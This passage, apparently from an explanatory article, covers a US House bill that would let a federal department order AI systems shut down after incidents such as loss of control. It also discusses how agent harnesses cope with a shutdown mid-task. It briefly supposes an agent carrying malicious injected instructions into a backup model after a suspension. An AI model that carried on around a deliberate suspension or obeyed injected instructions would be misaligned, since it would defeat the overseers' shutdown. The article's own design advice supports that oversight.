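- loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend

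The order has to be proportionate to the incident. The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

The bill excludes incidents that occur during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach, which preceded the bill, began during a test and involved an unreleased OpenAI model. The bill might therefore not have covered that breach.

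The bill had not passed by the end of November 2026. Broadband Breakfast reports that it was in the House Homeland Security Committee and that Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends in January. Otherwise, someone will have to reintroduce it. Its prospects may improve, since Democrats will control both chambers and have elected Lieu to their House leadership. But according to Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, President Trump said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority. Republican Senator John Kennedy has a separate kill switch bill. An attempt to speed it up failed in September, according to Mark (2026), in *Senate BLOCKS AI 'kill switch' bill*.

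### Work in progress under the US bill

Nothing in the House bill deals with tasks that a shutdown interrupts. It requires no grace period, no safe point and no repair of half-finished work. A few provisions come close:

- The department must consider moving operations that depend on the system to a backup or an earlier version.
- It must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.
- After an order, the company must preserve the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its *telemetry*, the data recorded about its operation.
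- The company must also notify users of the order where practicable, but the bill doesn't require it to do so before the shutdown.

Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the department would also have to publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down. Those standards could recommend a warning or a grace period, and the bill doesn't prevent an order from including one.

A similar shutdown happened in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*. The department lifted the restriction later that month. Any agent partway through a task on either model would have lost its model, whether or not it was doing anything wrong.

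Suppose this happened to the account-closing agent at second 9, after the refund. The harness, the database and the email service would still be running, but the next request to the model would return an error. If the harness relied on the model to choose every step, it could do nothing more, and the account would stay half closed. A saga log would avoid this, because recovery from it doesn't need a model.

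Some harnesses instead switch to a backup model when a request fails. This would keep a well-behaved agent working through a shutdown ordered because of an incident that didn't involve it. But if the agent prompted the order, perhaps because its saved conversation contained malicious instructions, the backup model would receive the same instructions and might continue the same work. A harness should therefore switch models automatically only after an ordinary outage, not after a deliberate suspension.
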